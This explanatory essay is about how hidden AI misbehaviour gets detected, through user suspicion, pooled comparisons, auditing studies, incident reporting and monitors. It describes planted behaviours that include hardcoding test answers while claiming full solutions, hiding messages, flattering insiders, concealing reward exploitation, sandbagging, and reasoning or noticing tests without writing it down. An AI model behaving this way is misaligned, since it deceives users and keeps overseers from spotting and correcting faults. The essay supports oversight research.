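Users notice some misbehaviour at once, such as when an assistant writes a program that crashes, whatever they think of the assistant's motives. Subtler failures take longer to notice. One of the hidden behaviours in AuditBench was to cheat on unsolvable programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases and presenting it as a full solution. For example, if the tests ask for the square roots of 4, 9 and 16, the program might just look up 2, 3 and 4 in a list. The user discovers this when they enter 25, and may well take it for an ordinary bug.

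Other misbehaviour never reaches the people who could object to it. Another AuditBench model hid messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when its task appeared to be producing training data for other models. A third gave nothing but praise to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else, so the public could have used it for years without seeing anything odd.

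The most serious risks may also arise mostly where customers can't see them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers catastrophic harm from misalignment that is already known or that appears only in certain contexts. The company judges such harm less likely to come from outside use of its models than from use inside the company. Employees are users too, but they may never read most of what an AI agent did overnight.

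An assistant's misbehaviour can be much easier or much harder to recognize than an ad. Research on whether people recognize advertising is a good guide to whether users will notice an assistant steering them within an answer. It underestimates how often they will notice faults that visibly spoil their work, and it doesn't apply to misbehaviour that happens where no user is looking.

### What one user's suspicion is worth

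Suppose an assistant has a million conversations and steers the user in 1% of them. Suppose also that 15% of the users it steers suspect it of doing so, and that 10% of the other users suspect it too, because they disagree with an answer or have read something alarming about chatbots.

| | Steered | Not steered |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Share of users who suspect steering | 15% | 10% |
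| Users who suspect steering | 1,500 | 99,000 |

Only 1,500 of the 100,500 suspicions are correct, or about 1.5%. The chance that any given conversation involved steering was already 1%, so a user's suspicion is very weak evidence of it. At ten minutes per suspicion, checking them all would take one staff member about eight years of full-time work.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 14.6% of people suspected bias when the chatbot hid its attempts at persuasion, compared with 10.7% when it only listed sponsored books first. These rates are fairly realistic for subtle steering.

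The gap between those two figures is uncertain, though. Salvi and colleagues put it between −2.4 and 10.4 percentage points after correcting for multiple comparisons. If the true gap is zero, a user's suspicion is no evidence that anything is wrong. Even for open persuasion, which 22.3% of people suspected, only about 2.1% of suspicions would be correct, taking 10.7% as the rate for everyone else.

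The researchers got these rates by asking people directly. In ordinary use nobody asks, so far fewer people would report a suspicion. But the reports wouldn't be more reliable just because there were fewer of them. If 1 in 100 suspicious users sent a report, the developer would get 15 correct reports and 990 mistaken ones, so still only 1.5% would be correct. That share would rise only if users were more likely to report real steering than imagined steering.

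User reports of misalignment are probably mostly correct when the fault is blatant. Hardly anybody would wrongly believe that a chatbot kept bringing up South African politics when asked about baseball. If 15% of 10,000 affected users reported this and only 0.01% of 990,000 other users did, there would be 1,500 correct reports and 99 mistaken ones, so about 94% would be correct. This helps explain why users caught Grok so quickly.

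### What 10,000 users' suspicions are worth

The same weak suspicions become very informative if someone can pool them and compare two groups. Suppose 10,000 people use a version of the assistant that steers them and another 10,000 use a version that doesn't. With the same rates as before, 1,500 people in the first group and 1,000 in the second suspect steering. Chance would typically shift the difference between the two percentages by only about half a point:

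√(0.15 × 0.85 / 10,000 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0047

The actual difference is 5 points, nearly 11 times as large. Chance can't plausibly explain it, even though most people in the first group noticed nothing and a tenth of the second group were wrong. About 700 people in each group would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Users report suspicion more often in the steered conversations, but this can be detected only by comparing those conversations with the rest. If the 10,000 steered conversations are scattered among the million and nobody knows which they are, the overall rate of suspicion is 10.05% instead of 10%. Chance would typically move the rate by 0.03 points, and a news story about ads in chatbots could move it by much more.

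Usually, only the provider can compare users of different versions of an assistant, because it knows which version each person used. OpenAI had two such groups when it tested its flattering update in April 2025, but it compared how much they liked and used the chatbot. Asking them whether the chatbot was too agreeable might have exposed the flattery, although in Jakesch's experiment, people were less likely to find a slanted writing assistant unbalanced when it agreed with them. If flattery makes people less suspicious, the group given the flattering version will report fewer problems than the other group.

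A provider also loses its comparison group once everyone has the new version. It could keep a small share of users on the old version for a few months, which would also reveal slow changes that no individual would notice. But a company that steers its users on purpose is very unlikely to publish the comparison it holds.

Medicine has long pooled individual reports of side effects, and *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (2025) applies the idea to AI systems that may treat some groups worse than others. It describes how people would have to report for their reports to be usable in estimating how often harm occurs. These conditions are needed because a hundred complaints from one group may mean that the system harms its members more, that more of them use it, or that they complain more readily. An outsider who collects complaints about a chatbot seldom knows how many conversations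 they came from.

Outsiders can also make their own comparisons. The study in which 10,000 Americans compared political answers from different models did this without the companies' help. This method works for questions anyone can type in, but not for steering that depends on what an assistant remembers about a particular user.

### How well do experts do by chatting?

If chatting with an assistant were enough to expose a hidden aim, skilled investigators who knew there was something to find should succeed. Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to get high scores by exploiting quirks in the software that graded its answers during training. For example, the model had learned that the software gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained the model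 to conceal this aim.

Four teams then had up to three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that could examine its internal workings and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed. One team's failure is weak evidence, since that team may have been unlucky. But its members were researchers who had three days and good reason to be suspicious, which ordinary users don't have. In a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, investigators who could see only the models' inputs and outputs also failed to identify models that were deliberately doing badly on tests.

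AuditBench replaced the human teams with an AI investigator, so the researchers could repeat the exercise many times. They trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 hidden behaviours and four training methods. The investigator, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, examined each model 16 times. It ended each attempt with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it had the most effective tool. That tool had another model write many varied openings, which the tested model then continued outside the normal chat format.

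The investigator's success varied widely between behaviours. By chatting, it reliably identified models that flattered users, promoted themselves or tried to form an emotional bond. It succeeded in 60 of 64 attempts when the model had a strong concern for animal welfare, but in only 17 of 64 when the model tended to agree with users who were wrong. This fits the evidence that people can often notice a flattering tone but seem less likely to notice when an assistant simply takes their side. On one model, the investigator found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting, compared with 15 of 16 when it had either of two tools.

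Part of the problem was that the bias appeared only in discussions of specific laws, which the investigator had no reason to bring up. Ordinary users might do better because some of them ask about specific laws. If 100 people each had the same independent 1 in 16 chance of finding the bias, at least one almost certainly would (1 − (15/16)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.8%). But if each of them also made ten guesses, only about six of the 1,000 guesses would be right.

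Users could still help by guessing what is wrong with an assistant and leaving somebody with better access to test the guesses. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that it is easy to check whether the evidence supports a guess but hard to come up with the right one. A single complaint that an assistant "always runs down new laws on AI" is weak evidence, but a developer can ask the model 500 questions about such laws in an afternoon.

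Better access doesn't guarantee success either. On the models hardest to audit, no tool raised the success rate more than about two percentage points above chatting. The audited models may also be a poor guide to real assistants, because the researchers planted each behaviour with a short course of narrow training, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops by itself. But a more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 would presumably have found more.

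Reading a model's written reasoning also helps investigators, at least for now. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes tests on models with planted biases. Auditors who relied on the models' text did much better when a model's reasoning openly mentioned its bias (correlation 0.79). Grok's users benefited from its displayed reasoning in the same way.

This advantage may be shrinking. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If an assistant can work out how to steer someone without writing down its reasoning, users and outside investigators will have only its answer to examine.

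### Audits, incident reports and monitors

Independent auditors can ask for an assistant's hidden instructions and logs, which users never see. Salvi and colleagues recommend auditing both the instructions and the model's behaviour. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to have evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would verify its safety practices and report incidents. This access would address the main weakness of pooled complaints, because the auditors could see which users had which version. But a company can end an arrangement it sets up voluntarily.

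AI incident reporting currently depends heavily on someone noticing a fault. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the two main databases of AI incidents hold hundreds of cases, drawn mostly from news and trade media. A fault usually gets in only if someone recognized it and a journalist reported it, so subtle steering of users is likely to be missing.

A government could instead require developers to report what they find. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says such a system has to specify which events count, what information to include, who must report, who else may, and who receives the results. Who must report matters most here, because a system that relied on the public would have missed cases such as the false murder tip in Philadelphia. The report also notes that aviation regulators encourage voluntary reports by offering limited immunity from enforcement.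 Without something similar, a developer that searches its logs carefully could look worse than one that doesn't search at all.

Monitors are automated systems that check what an AI system does while it is in use. They can read every conversation and don't depend on the user being suspicious, and they also cover work that no customer sees. As AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains, they can trigger a safeguard or call in a human reviewer before harm occurs. (AISI is the UK government's AI Security Institute.)

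A fairly good monitor's alarms would also be right far more often than users' suspicions. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of steered conversations and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In the example with a million conversations, it would raise 9,000 correct alarms and 9,900 false ones, so nearly half would be right, compared with 1.5% of users' suspicions. The monitor's rates are hypothetical, and AISI cautions that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

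Some monitoring methods examine a model's internal activity instead of its text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to translate another's internal activity into ordinary sentences, and a third to reconstruct the activity from those sentences. An accurate reconstruction means the sentences captured much of the information, but not that every sentence is true. AI investigators given these translations were better at finding what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model than those using other methods. During tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the translations also revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention this in its output, so a user couldn't have learned it from the conversation.

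Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that look inside the model, because its written reasoning may reveal less in future. But with monitors, as with audits, somebody has to decide what to look for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering version of ChatGPT, but users complained about the flattery.
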